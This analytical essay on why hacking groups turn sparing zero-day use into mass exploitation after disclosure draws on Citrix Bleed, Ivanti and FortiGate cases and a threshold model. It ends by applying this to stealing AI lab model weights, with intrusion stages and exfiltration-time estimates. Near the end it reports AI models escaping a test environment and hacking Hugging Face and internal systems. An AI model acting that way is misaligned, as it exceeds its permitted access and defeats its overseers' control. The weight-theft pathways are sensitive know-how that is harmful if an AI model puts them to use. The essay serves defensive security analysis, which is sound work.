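Some attackers had a working exploit about a week before the first public ones. Between 16 and 19 October, intruders used it to break into Xfinity, a US cable and internet provider that had not yet installed the patch. The breach exposed data on about 36 million people (The Record's *36 million people affected by data breach at Xfinity*). Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought the public code had not necessarily triggered the mass attacks, because several groups clearly already had technical details (SecurityWeek's *Mass Exploitation of ‘Citrix Bleed’ Vulnerability Underway*). They could have worked these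 out from the patch, which had been available for six days when the Xfinity break-in began.

The best-documented criminal attackers worked with LockBit, which supplies ransomware to affiliates who carry out the break-ins. CISA's *#StopRansomware*, an advisory written with the FBI and Australian authorities, relies partly on evidence from Boeing, which found that LockBit affiliates had used the flaw to enter its parts and distribution business. Nodar (2023), in *CISA issues joint Cybersecurity Advisory on Citrix Bleed*, collects press reports that link the flaw to three more LockBit victims: the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the logistics company DP World and the law firm Allen & Overy.

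The evidence is stronger for Boeing than for the bank. Boeing investigated its own systems and gave the results to the government. For the bank, the public evidence included Beaumont's finding that it had an unpatched NetScaler device, which shows only that attackers could have used the flaw.

Other criminal groups were involved besides LockBit. Chris Duggan of the security firm KryptoKloud linked some of the attacking addresses to affiliates of two other ransomware groups, AlphV and BlackBasta, and others to access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access. Unit 42 also saw ransomware groups exploiting the flaw in cases it worked on.

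Nobody has published the share of break-ins that came from ransomware groups. The list of known victims probably overstates it, because ransomware is hard to miss and the gangs often name their victims publicly to pressure them, while a spy who copied some files and left might never be noticed. CISA's warnings to about 300 organisations do not help estimate the share, because they went to organisations with vulnerable devices whether or not anyone had attacked them.

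### Why stolen login sessions survived the patch

When someone logs in to a NetScaler device, the device gives their browser a session token, a secret code that the browser sends with each later request so that the user does not have to keep entering a password. The device holds these tokens in its memory, and Citrix Bleed leaked pieces of that memory. An attacker who found a token in the leaked memory could use it to get the same access as the real user without entering a password or passing a second check, such as a code from a phone, because the real user had already done both.

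The patch stopped the leak but did not cancel the tokens the device had already issued. Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) warned that hijacked sessions might continue after the update, and Mandiant had seen attackers use session data stolen before a victim patched. Citrix told owners to install the patch and then end every active session, which makes all users log in again and the stolen tokens useless. The stolen machine keys in the SharePoint attacks caused a similar problem.

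Ending the sessions did not remove an intruder who had already gained other ways in. Mandiant saw attackers steal passwords, move to other machines and install ordinary remote-control programs. An organisation that found signs of this had to investigate its whole network.

Stolen sessions also make a surge harder to date. An intruder could steal a session token on 9 October and first use it on 11 October, after the owner had patched. An investigator who dated break-ins by the first suspicious login would place this one after disclosure, even though the attacker had exploited the flaw before disclosure.

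### What else can make attacks appear to rise?

Newcomers copying public exploits probably explain much of the rise in late October, because it followed the release of exploit code so quickly. Investigators can rule out copying for a particular break-in if it happened before any exploit was public, as at Xfinity, but a newcomer could still have built an exploit from the patch. To rule out newcomers as the cause of the whole rise, investigators would need to find the original group's own tools or servers, not just common office tools, in most of the new break-ins.

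Part of a surge can also come from defenders starting to look for intrusions. The August intrusion is a small example. Mandiant found it in mid-October, so a chart of intrusions by date of discovery would count it in the rise after disclosure, even though the break-in happened during the quiet period.

Dating the break-ins correctly does not remove all of this bias, because NetScaler devices did not log the requests that exploited the flaw. According to HKCERT, investigators could look for past attacks only if the victim had separate equipment that recorded its web traffic; without it, they could only observe new attacks as they happened. Many early attacks may therefore have left no record, which would make the increase after disclosure look steeper than it was.

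Better data would come from equipment that recorded traffic to the same devices from August to November. Investigators could search all of it for the same kind of request and count the attacks each week. New interest from defenders could not explain a sharp rise in that count, because the recording was the same throughout.

Security researchers' scans can also inflate attack counts. In late October, Beaumont published a program that tested whether a NetScaler server was vulnerable. If it sent requests similar to an attacker's, a sensor could have counted its users as attackers. CISA warned that some of the addresses in its advisory might come from legitimate activity. Investigators can exclude researchers by checking what happened after the request. A researcher has no reason to use a stolen session, explore the network or lock files, so the Boeing and Xfinity break-ins were not scans. If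 only the request was recorded, researchers may be willing to confirm which addresses are theirs.

The public figures for Citrix Bleed are too inconsistent to separate these effects. Beaumont said that attackers had stolen session tokens from more than 20,000 servers by 28 October. At about the same time, Shadowserver could see almost 5,500 unpatched devices, and Beaumont thought that roughly half of NetScaler customers had yet to patch. Those two figures would suggest a total of about 11,000 devices, far fewer than 20,000. Cimpanu also found some of the numbers odd and thought the differences depended on what each organisation could see. Even if 20,000 is right, nobody knows how many of the stolen tokens attackers went on to use.

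### How much do attacks normally rise?

Sharp rises in attacks after disclosure were common long before the recent state campaigns. Bilge and Dumitras found in a 2012 study that attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. Their 2013 paper, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, explains how they reached this result using records from computers running the security company Symantec's products between 2008 and 2011.

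The researchers began with public lists of known flaws and found the malicious programs that Symantec had linked to each one. They searched 225 million antivirus detections for the exact files involved, then looked up those files in a separate database of about 300 million files that people had downloaded. This database recorded every program, whether or not anyone knew it was harmful at the time, so they could find old attacks that nobody had noticed. If one of the files had appeared on a computer before the flaw's disclosure, they counted the flaw as a zero-day. They found 18 zero-days, 11 of which were previously unknown.

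Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Afterwards, the number of different malicious files exploiting each flaw grew by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Some of these files were probably the same exploit repackaged, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this could explain such a large increase. They thought it more likely that other malware authors were reusing exploits that had already worked.

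The study provides little evidence of how states behave, because it did not identify the attackers and covered only Windows computers and programs written for them. It also missed about eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts had reported, including some used in targeted attacks, the kind most likely to involve spies. Detection bias could also affect the size of the increase, because the search started from files that Symantec's antivirus software could detect. The count would omit any early version that the software never detected.

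Even with these limits, the study shows that attacks can multiply after disclosure without any state group changing its plans. A 2006 study by Arora and colleagues, which Mosk cites, supports this. It found that both disclosure and the release of a patch increase the frequency of attacks in the short run. An increase alone is therefore weak evidence that a state has changed its behaviour, because attacks would probably increase anyway.

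The timing is not much more informative. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 75,807 flaws by Householder and colleagues, in which only 3,164, about 4%, had public exploit code. Half of those exploits appeared within two days, although a few very late ones raised the average to 91 days. When public code appears, it often arrives in the same few days that a state group might be rushing to use its exploit. The public code for Citrix Bleed came about two weeks after the patch, which was slower than usual, and the Xfinity break-in stands out from the later attacks only because of this gap.

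### A state group that attacked thousands before disclosure

A state group may also attack widely from the start. In 2022 a Chinese espionage group exploited an undisclosed flaw in FortiGate firewalls, edge devices made by the US company Fortinet. The Dutch military intelligence service found that the group knew of the flaw at least two months before Fortinet disclosed it and compromised 14,000 devices in that time, according to the Dutch NCSC's *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices*. The victims included dozens of governments, international organisations and many defence companies.

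The group continued after disclosure, and Techzine reports that the total rose to more than 20,000, but the group did not necessarily speed up. If the first 14,000 break-ins took two months, it was compromising about 230 devices a day. At that pace, another 6,000 would take about 26 days. The campaign continued into 2023, so the group may well have taken longer than that, which would mean it slowed down.

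Help Net Security's *20,000 FortiGate appliances compromised by Chinese hackers* reports that the group later installed malware called COATHANGER, but only on the devices of relevant targets. One of these devices was on a network used for research and development with the Dutch Ministry of Defence, where investigators found the malware in 2023. UTA0178 seems to have worked similarly with Ivanti devices, but it gained most of its access after disclosure, while the FortiGate group had gained most of its access before.

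The Dutch government did not announce the FortiGate figure of 14,000 until June 2024, about a year and a half after the disclosure. Until then, the group appeared from public reports to have used the flaw much more sparingly. Some other campaigns that appear to begin with a few careful break-ins may have been just as broad. This is less likely for the Ivanti attacks of January 2024, because the break-ins that victims reported to Volexity dated from the day after disclosure.

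### Do states other than China make this switch?

At least one Russian group has changed its behaviour after a disclosure. In October 2016 APT28, also called Pawn Storm or Fancy Bear, was using a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player together with a flaw in Windows. Google reported the flaws to Adobe and Microsoft on 21 October. Adobe released a patch within days, but Microsoft didn't release one until the second week of November, and Google disclosed the Windows flaw before then.

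Trend Micro, which had been following the group, found that it had at first used the exploits only against very high-profile targets. SecurityWeek reports that after the disclosure and Adobe's patch, the group sent several waves of malicious emails to embassies and governments around the world. SC Media quotes Trend Micro as saying the group "started to expose much more targets" to the flaws, in campaigns from 28 October to early November. Some of these emails carried only the Flash exploit, which no longer worked on computers with Adobe's update. The group probably expected many embassies and ministries to be slow to install it.

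Fancy Bear's surge is better evidence of a change in behaviour than anything in the Citrix Bleed case, because one firm watched the same group before and after its exploits became known. Trend Micro told IBTimes UK that the group had tried to get the most out of the exploits before they lost their value (*Russia-linked Fancy Bear hacker group ramped up attacks*).

But the change was much smaller than in the Ivanti attacks. APT28 still chose its targets, and each victim had to open an email or follow a link. A Microsoft executive had called the group's campaign "low volume", which may have been accurate at the start of November, when the expansion was only a few days old.

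An episode a year later looks similar but is much less clear. Adobe patched another Flash flaw on 16 October 2017, and two days later Proofpoint detected APT28 using it (Proofpoint's *APT28 racing to exploit CVE-2017-11292 Flash vulnerability before patches are deployed*). Another group, BlackOasis, had reportedly used the flaw earlier. SC Media's *APT28 joins BlackOasis in exploiting latest Adobe Flash vulnerability* reports that Proofpoint did not know whether APT28 had bought the exploit, built it from the patch or found the flaw independently. There is no sign that APT28 used the exploit quietly beforehand, so it looks more like a group new to the flaw hurrying to attack before people patched.

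Investigators have good evidence of only a few cases in the past ten years in which one state group first used an exploit quietly and then widened its attacks. By comparison, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a count by Charrier and Weiner of 97 flaws disclosed in 2023 alone that attackers had used as zero-days. Many zero-days belong to criminals or spyware companies, so the share of state groups' zero-days that follow this pattern is higher than these figures suggest. Investigators have also probably missed some cases, since the date of first exploitation is rarely public.

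Most of the known cases involve China. This could reflect how Chinese groups behave, since several of them share exploits and they often attack edge devices, which suit mass attacks. But surges against edge devices are also easier to discover. Volexity could count hacked Ivanti devices from outside, whereas a larger email campaign is visible mainly to the recipients and the companies that filter their mail. Most of the investigators in these cases also work for firms in the United States or allied countries. They are less likely to see operations by those countries' own intelligence agencies, and may be less willing to publish what they do see.

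The 2016 attacks show that the behaviour is not unique to China, but one clear Russian case is not enough to compare how often each country's groups do it. A fair comparison would have to include every zero-day that investigators have linked to each state, even those that never led to a surge, and count victims by the date of the break-in.

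## Why would a careful state group start attacking everyone?

A group has reason to use an exploit sparingly only if the exploit will still work later. While the flaw is secret, every attack risks revealing it, so a group that may want to break into an important target next year has to leave many lesser targets alone today. Once a patch is coming or the flaw is public, the group gains little by holding back, and a target that was not worth the risk last week becomes worth attacking. A group can therefore switch from careful to reckless attacks without changing its aims.

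### When to use an exploit and when to wait

Two researchers at the University of Michigan turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, imagine someone who owns an exploit and decides in each period, such as a year, whether to use it. The owner knows how much there is to gain now, which they call the stakes, s. The owner does not know the stakes in any future period, only how often high and low ones tend to come up. The decision depends on four other quantities:

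- P, or persistence, is the chance that an exploit the owner leaves unused this period will still work in the next.
- S, or stealth, is the chance that an exploit the owner does use will still work in the next.
- w is the discount factor. If w is 0.9, a gain of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today.
- V is the total value of a working exploit to its owner, counting all the gains it can expect from now on.

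Using the exploit now brings in s, plus the chance of using it again later, which is worth wSV. Waiting brings in nothing now but leaves a better chance of having the exploit later, worth wPV. Attacking is the better choice when s + wSV is at least wPV, which rearranges to:

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the threshold the stakes have to reach. P − S is how much holding back improves the exploit's chance of survival. If holding back makes no difference, the threshold is zero and any gain justifies an attack.

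Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes, from 1 to 6. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using the exploit halves its chance of survival. If P is only 0.1, the owner should attack on every roll. If P is 1, the owner should wait for a 4 or more. Greater stealth has the opposite effect to a higher P, because an owner who rarely gets caught has less reason to save the exploit.

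The model may also explain why criminals often skip the quiet phase. A thief who sells stolen card details gains about as much in one period as in the next, so he has little reason to wait. Spies have more reason to wait, because a few of their targets are worth far more than the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and w is 0.99. While the flaw is secret, P is 0.95 and S is 0.60. The threshold T depends on V, and V depends on T, so the owner has to work out both together.

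An owner with threshold T attacks in a share 1 − T of periods and gains (1 + T)/2 on average each time. The value of the exploit is therefore:

V = (1 − T²)/2 + (1 − T)wSV + TwPV

The first term is the expected gain this period. The other two are the future value of the exploit if the owner uses it and if the owner waits. Now write a for w(P − S) and b for 1 − wS. The attack rule makes the best threshold T = aV, and substituting this into the equation gives aT² − 2bT + a = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is:

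T = (b − √(b² − a²)) / a

With the numbers above, a is 0.99 × 0.35 = 0.3465 and b is 1 − 0.594 = 0.406. The square root is 0.2116, so T is 0.1944 / 0.3465, or about 0.56, and V is about 1.62. The owner attacks at 44% of opportunities.

Now suppose the owner learns that a patch is close, so that P falls to 0.10 and S to 0.06. Then a is 0.0396, b is 0.9406, and T falls to about 0.02, so the owner attacks at 98% of opportunities. The threshold is about 27 times lower than before, mostly because P − S has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.04. The rest of the fall comes from V, which drops to 0.53 because the exploit will probably stop working soon.

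The change is even larger if a few targets are worth far more than the others. Axelrod and Iliev represent this with a die with faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same survival chances as above, the owner of a secret exploit should attack only on a 16 or a 32, a third of rolls, but on every roll when a patch is close.

When the Ivanti flaws became public in January 2024, the first patches were still three weeks away, and the attackers' exploits would keep working for some time. But the attackers could no longer keep the flaws secret by holding back, so P and S were nearly equal and the threshold was close to zero. In the model, the loss of secrecy alone is enough to produce a surge, even if the exploit will work for weeks.

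| Situation | P | S | Value of exploit (V) | Threshold (T) | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw still secret | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Patch expected very soon | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Flaw public, patch some weeks away | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0 | 100% |

The same group's January 2025 campaign fits the model less well. The threshold, meaning the stakes at which an attack is worthwhile, should again have been close to zero after disclosure, but no surge by the group is known. The model doesn't account for how many vulnerable devices remain, and Ivanti's same-day patch may have left too few to produce a visible surge.

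All of these inputs are guesses. A University of Kent blog post objected that the model's users have to guess probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, including the effect of an attack. This is a good reason not to trust a threshold of exactly 0.56, but it matters less for the main result, because the threshold falls towards zero whenever P and S come close together, whatever the other numbers are.

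The model describes what an owner should do, which may differ from what states do. Axelrod and Iliev apply the same reasoning to China's 2010 halt of rare-earth exports to Japan, a form of pressure that could work only once, and conclude that China used it too early.

### How long did exploits usually last?

Waiting makes sense only if secret exploits tend to survive, and for a long time they did. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examined data on 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016, obtained from an anonymous group whose products governments use. For the 127 exploits where an estimate was possible, the flaw stayed out of public view for an estimated average of 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

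These figures provide a check on the worked example. If the risk of discovery is constant over time, as Ablon and Bogart assumed, an exploit with an average life of 6.9 years has a 95% chance of surviving for about four months, so one period in the example is about four months long. Axelrod and Iliev use the 312-day average for zero-day attacks as a benchmark for exploits already in use. At constant risk, that gives a 66% chance of surviving four months, fairly close to the 60% in the example. However, the example assumes a very patient owner. If a gain a year away is worth 0.9 of a gain today, as in the original paper, the threshold for a secret exploit falls from 0.56 to about 0.50.

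P may have been higher than these lifetimes suggest, because the group's customers had probably used some of the exploits, and use makes discovery more likely. Ablon and Bogart also calculated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock in a typical year, less than half the rate that an average life of 6.9 years implies. This is probably because that calculation included exploits whose fate was uncertain, or which had stopped working without anyone discovering the flaw. On either figure, an owner who left an exploit unused for a year could expect it to still work.

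But the owner could not tell which exploits would last. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, types of exploit, operating systems, and open and closed source code, and found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long or short life. A warning that a patch is coming is valuable because the owner cannot learn this from the exploit itself.

The data came from one skilled group, so other groups' exploits may have had different lifetimes. Exploits the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The data also predate the AI tools that now find flaws in large numbers, and those tools may have shortened exploit lifetimes.

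### From more attacks to attacks on everyone

The model explains why a group would attack more readily, but it covers only one decision about one exploit. In a surge, the group also has to decide how many victims to attack at once.

Suppose each break-in has a 1% chance of exposing the exploit, independently of the others. The chance that the exploit is still secret is 90% after ten break-ins, 37% after 100, and less than 1% after 500. A group that wants to keep the exploit secret therefore has to stop at a few dozen victims, but one that has already attacked 500 has little secrecy left to lose by attacking another thousand. On these assumptions, a group does best by attacking either very few victims or very many, which may be why the number of victims tends to jump instead of rising gradually.

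The risk of exposure per victim can be much lower than 1%. The group that attacked FortiGate firewalls in 2022 broke into 14,000 devices in the two months before disclosure. It would have needed a risk of about one in 20,000 per break-in to have a 50% chance of getting that far without exposure. A group attacking edge devices may reasonably expect a risk this low and decide that it has little need to hold back at any stage.

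Other groups may hold the same exploit. In the worked example, using a secret exploit reduces its chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.60. If a second group uses it at every opportunity, that chance is 0.60 even when the first group holds back, and about 0.38 when both attack. The first group's threshold for attacking then falls from 0.56 to 0.18, so it should attack at 82% of opportunities even with no patch on the way. With three other active groups, the threshold falls to about 0.05.

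This could help explain why several groups attacked Exchange within days of one another. Once one group began to attack widely, the others had less to gain by waiting, even without coordination. They would still have needed the exploit. How often rival states hold the same exploits is unknown, because Ablon and Bogart could compare one private stock only with publicly known flaws.

A group may also have other exploits in reserve. In the same study, the researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after identifying a flaw. The 22 days exclude the time spent finding the flaw, which is usually longer. A group that can easily replace an exploit loses less by exposing it, so it has less reason to be careful from the start.

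### The costs that remain

Even when an exploit is about to expire, the attacker can lose something by using it. If c stands for what the attacker loses by making one more attack, the rule becomes s ≥ c + w(P − S)V. As a patch approaches, w(P − S)V shrinks towards zero, so the threshold for attacking a target falls towards c. Axelrod and Iliev recognise that an attack can bring losses, such as greater vigilance by victims or political damage, but they do not estimate them.

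Attacking widely can also expose the group's other tools, such as the web shell that gave away the Ivanti attackers. A group can limit this exposure by using tools it can replace easily on most victims and saving its better ones, much as the hackers who broke into Barracuda's gateways did. The crude final stage of the BlueMoon kit may reflect the same choice, or haste.

Diplomatic and legal consequences can follow an attack, but they can take years to arrive. *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* (Greig, 2026) describes the case against two men whom US prosecutors accuse of taking part in the 2021 Hafnium campaign. Italian police arrested one of them, Xu Zewei, in Milan in July 2025, and he was in US custody by April 2026. The State Department offered the reward in October 2026 for information about the other, Zhang Yu. A hacker deciding what to do in the last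 days before a patch would probably give little weight to an arrest more than four years later.

Staff time could be a more immediate limit. A group that breaks into thousands of networks cannot search them all, so most of the break-ins might seem pointless.

### Breaking in first and choosing targets later

Groups can get around the shortage of staff by breaking in first and spying later. In the sequence Scenarelli of Recorded Future described to The Record, a group may run a slow campaign against "a few dozen really high value targets" while a flaw is secret. When the group is about to lose its advantage, it tries to get into anything it can reach. Afterwards, it decides which victims matter most and tries to move further into their networks.

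Axelrod and Iliev assume in their model that the owner of an exploit knows the stakes before attacking, but a group with a few days left does not have time to research thousands of organisations. If one device in a hundred belongs to a valuable target and the break-ins are automated, it is easier to attack all hundred than to work out which one matters. The group can leave a web shell on each device and look through the list later, since the web shells may still give it access after the patch has closed the vulnerability.

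The Ivanti and FortiGate attacks fit this account, because the intruders broke into devices in bulk but seem to have followed up on only a minority of them. Both cases are also consistent with a group that knew from the start which victims it wanted and compromised the rest in case they proved useful.

Some groups collect more access than they can use. Sophos had worked on about a dozen break-ins by Storm-2603, the ransomware group among the SharePoint attackers, and not all had led to ransomware. Pilling told The Record that the group was "bottlenecked" by its number of people. A breached organisation may escape serious harm only because the intruders lack the people to follow up, and it cannot tell from the break-in alone whether they still intend to.

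### Contractors paid by results

Some of the hackers may care less about preserving an exploit than a government would. A contractor that earns money from each successful break-in has a reason to attack more victims, and if the exploit belongs to someone else, its loss may not hurt the contractor.

The best public evidence about such incentives concerns i-Soon, the Chinese contractor whose chat logs leaked. The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* names eight people who worked for the company and two Chinese police officers as defendants. It alleges that i-Soon charged China's security and police ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked, with extra fees for analysing the contents. Sometimes a ministry chose the target, and sometimes i-Soon hacked victims on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. According to The Record, US officials said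 the hackers often "cast a wide net" and then searched the stolen information for anything they could sell.

These practices may extend to APT27, which took part in both the Exchange and SharePoint attacks. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* lists members of the group among the defendants and describes the hackers as freelancers or i-Soon employees working at the ministries' direction. The announcement does not show how anyone paid for the Exchange or SharePoint attacks.

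Payment by results does not always make hackers careless. i-Soon's first rule for deceptive emails, repeated three times, was "No batch sending", because repeated messages are easier to detect. A contractor that owns its exploits also loses future sales when defenders discover one. A contractor paid for each inbox has the same incentive every month, so payment alone cannot explain why attacks on Ivanti devices jumped on 11 January 2024. It could explain why a group's threshold for attacking was low to begin with, or why the group thought even small organisations were worth attacking once the flaw was public.

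### Weak central control

A single authority that controlled every exploit could order its hackers to save the best ones. China's system appears to be less unified. i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, and the Department of Justice says these bureaus sometimes operate independently. If several of them have access to the same exploit, each has reason to fear that another will use it first and expose it. As the example with two groups shows, this fear can make it sensible for each bureau to use the exploit early and widely, even if the state as a whole would do better to wait.

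The charges over the Hafnium campaign complicate this explanation. Greig reports that prosecutors called the campaign "indiscriminate" but also said that the Ministry of State Security and its Shanghai bureau had ordered the two men's hacks. If so, the men were not acting on their own. But the orders may not have included attacking thousands of servers, and Greig does not report who decided to do that. The state may have chosen the targets that mattered and left the rest to the hackers.

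### Cover for the important targets

Attacking many victims could also hide the few that a group wants. Investigators have limited time, and a ministry that finds the same web shell as thousands of small businesses may conclude that nobody singled it out.

Some evidence suggests that hackers use conspicuous crime as cover. Pilling told The Record that another group, which Sophos calls BRONZE STARLIGHT, seemed to use ransomware to give a believable explanation for a break-in and to destroy evidence. Sophos considered the same possibility for Storm-2603, but it saw no activity suggesting that the group had aims beyond ransomware. The group's victims included a government department, large telecoms companies and an organisation connected to the nuclear sector.

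Cover has two weaknesses as a general explanation for surges. A mass attack makes defenders everywhere search their devices and install patches, including the defenders of the targets the group wants to hide. It also often comes too late to hide the earliest intrusions. Volexity had been investigating the Ivanti attackers for about a month when they began to attack widely, so the surge could not have concealed the victim that gave them away. At most, it could have hidden valuable targets that the group first reached during the surge.

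## What could a surge do to an AI lab?

A surge could give a state group a way into an AI lab's network, but the group would still have to find something worth stealing and get it out. The obvious target is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. Weights are large and closely guarded, so a group that expects only a few days of access may do better to take logins, research notes or the lab's list of unpatched flaws. There is no public report of a state surge reaching a lab's weights.

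### Chance victim or chosen target

A surge may hit a lab only because it uses common VPN, browser or server software. Or a state may be saving an exploit for one particular lab and use it early because a patch is coming. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) makes a similar distinction between "ubiquitous" flaws, in software that many organisations use, and "target-specific" flaws, which an attacker looks for after choosing a victim. States invest heavily in ubiquitous flaws because they can use one exploit in many operations.

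Attackers at first treat a lab they hit by chance like any other victim. In January 2024 the Ivanti attackers planted much the same web shell on small and large victims. Volexity warned that the group had probably had time to make use of these break-ins before owners applied the mitigation, according to The Record's *Ivanti spots ‘sharp increase’ in targeting of VPN*. Someone in such a group would still have to notice that a device belonged to an AI lab. But the lab's name would probably put it near the top of the list of victims to follow up, so the lab could not rely on the group having too few staff to get to it.

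A group that has saved an exploit for one lab probably knows that lab better, and may have studied its staff, mapped parts of its network and prepared tools for the later stages. A coming patch could force the group to attack before this work is finished, which makes mistakes more likely. However, it can use the exploit to plant lasting access before the patch arrives and complete the theft later. If the flaw is in software that only the lab uses, no vendor will announce a patch, and the group would have to watch for signs that the lab was about to repair or replace the software. No case of this kind is publicly known, so the idea rests on the threshold model.

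The lab may not be able to tell which of these has happened, because a state that used its saved exploit during a wider surge could leave the same sort of web shell as other attackers.

This also makes it hard to say which attacks a security standard covers. In May 2025 Anthropic described the protections it had introduced under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. They cover state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that target the company specifically, for example with new combinations of exploits or by compromising an insider. A state group that planted web shells on every VPN it could reach might fall within the standard. Once someone in that group used the web shell at Anthropic to look for model weights, the attack would be aimed at Anthropic and the standard would no longer cover it.

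### From an edge device to the weights

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways an attacker could steal a lab's model weights. One is to exploit flaws, such as those in VPNs, that the vendor knows about but has not fully patched. Keeping software up to date is not enough to stop these attacks, so a lab also needs defences against intruders who have already got in.

Where the intruder starts depends on which software they exploit. A hacked VPN puts the intruder at the entrance to the internal network, on a device that handles employees' logins. A browser exploit such as BlueMoon puts the intruder on an employee's computer. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its computers, which blocks less sophisticated malware. This might have stopped BlueMoon when it downloaded an ordinary program and tried to run it, but would be less useful against a kit that stayed in the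 computer's memory.

The intruder then collects logins. Proofpoint found that the fake Google extension in the BlueMoon attacks could record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy cookies, the small browser files that often hold session tokens. As in the Citrix Bleed attacks, an intruder can use a stolen token to get past a second check, such as a hardware key. Anthropic makes sessions expire, which limits how long a stolen token works. RAND was particularly concerned about emergency access rights, which administrators or legal staff may hold, because these can bypass many defences at once.

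With a working login, the intruder can try to reach more important machines. RAND gives the example of hackers who broke into a poorly protected test server at the Sands hotel company, found a senior engineer's login there and used it to get into the rest of the network. Labs try to prevent this by dividing their networks into separate parts and giving each account as little access as possible.

These barriers have failed at a leading lab, although the intruder was not a state. In July 2026, OpenAI said its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had reduced the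 models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities.

OpenAI then removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems, reduced permanent access rights and began logging more activity, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It was also changing its network so that one hacked program would not automatically give access to others. These changes should also slow a human intruder.

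Reaching the weights requires permissions that few employees have. An Anthropic employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time, so one stolen account should not be enough to reach them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists approval by several people among its controls. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and limits the rate at which authorised staff can use the systems that give access to them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

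Encryption does not fully protect the weights, because a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls that computer may be able to read them. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a program is using it, but the technology was not ready for this purpose in mid-2024. Extra copies also add risk, because a lab may keep weights on separate systems for training, research, internal use and public service, and an intruder needs only the least protected copy.

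The last stage is sending the weights out. Anthropic limits the flow of data from the systems that hold weights and can block suspicious traffic. OpenAI restricts outgoing connections by default when it runs models. In November 2026 it said it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is meant to contain the models, but it would also deny a human intruder a direct route out of the training system. OpenAI cannot do the same for models that customers use online.

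### How long would copying take?

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in two bytes. The weights then take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

This estimate assumes that the intruder already has access to all the weights and can send them at a steady rate. A trillion parameters is a round number, since leading labs rarely publish the size of their models. A model five times as large would take five times as long to send. An intruder could also cut the time to a quarter by storing each parameter in half a byte before sending the weights, though this would probably reduce the model's quality.

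Ivanti's customers waited 21 days between disclosure and the first patches. An intruder would need to average 8.8 megabits per second to copy 2 terabytes of weights in that time. The first known BlueMoon attack came six days before the fixed browser's general release, and copying the weights in six days would require 31 megabits per second. These are minimum rates, because they leave no time for getting from the VPN or browser to the weights. A group that hacked a lab's VPN on the day of Ivanti's disclosure would have had two and a half days to reach the weights if it could copy them at 10 megabits per second, or 19 days at 100 megabits per second.

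But an intruder with lasting access can keep copying after the patch, until someone notices. Over 400 days, about as long as some intruders have stayed on edge devices, the copying would require an average of less than 0.5 megabits per second.

Limits on outgoing traffic therefore protect the weights only if the lab detects the copying before it is complete. Anthropic gave the same reason for its own limits in May 2025. It expected to eventually set them so low that even an intruder who controlled much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights unnoticed. It called the controls "preliminary" and did not say what rate they allowed.

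RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. The volume of ordinary traffic may help explain the disagreement. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A service that sent its customers a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would use 32 megabits per second. A thief could copy 2 terabytes at that rate in just under six days, so a limit high enough for customer traffic could also be high enough for a theft. A strict limit is much easier to apply to systems that only store weights, because they have little reason to send out large amounts of data.

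### What is quicker to take?

Much of what a lab would want to protect is far smaller than its weights. The sizes in the last two rows below are guesses.

| What the intruder copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits | At 10 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| Weights, half a byte per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
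| Source code and research documents | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| A thousand detailed flaw reports | 100 megabytes | 1 second | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |

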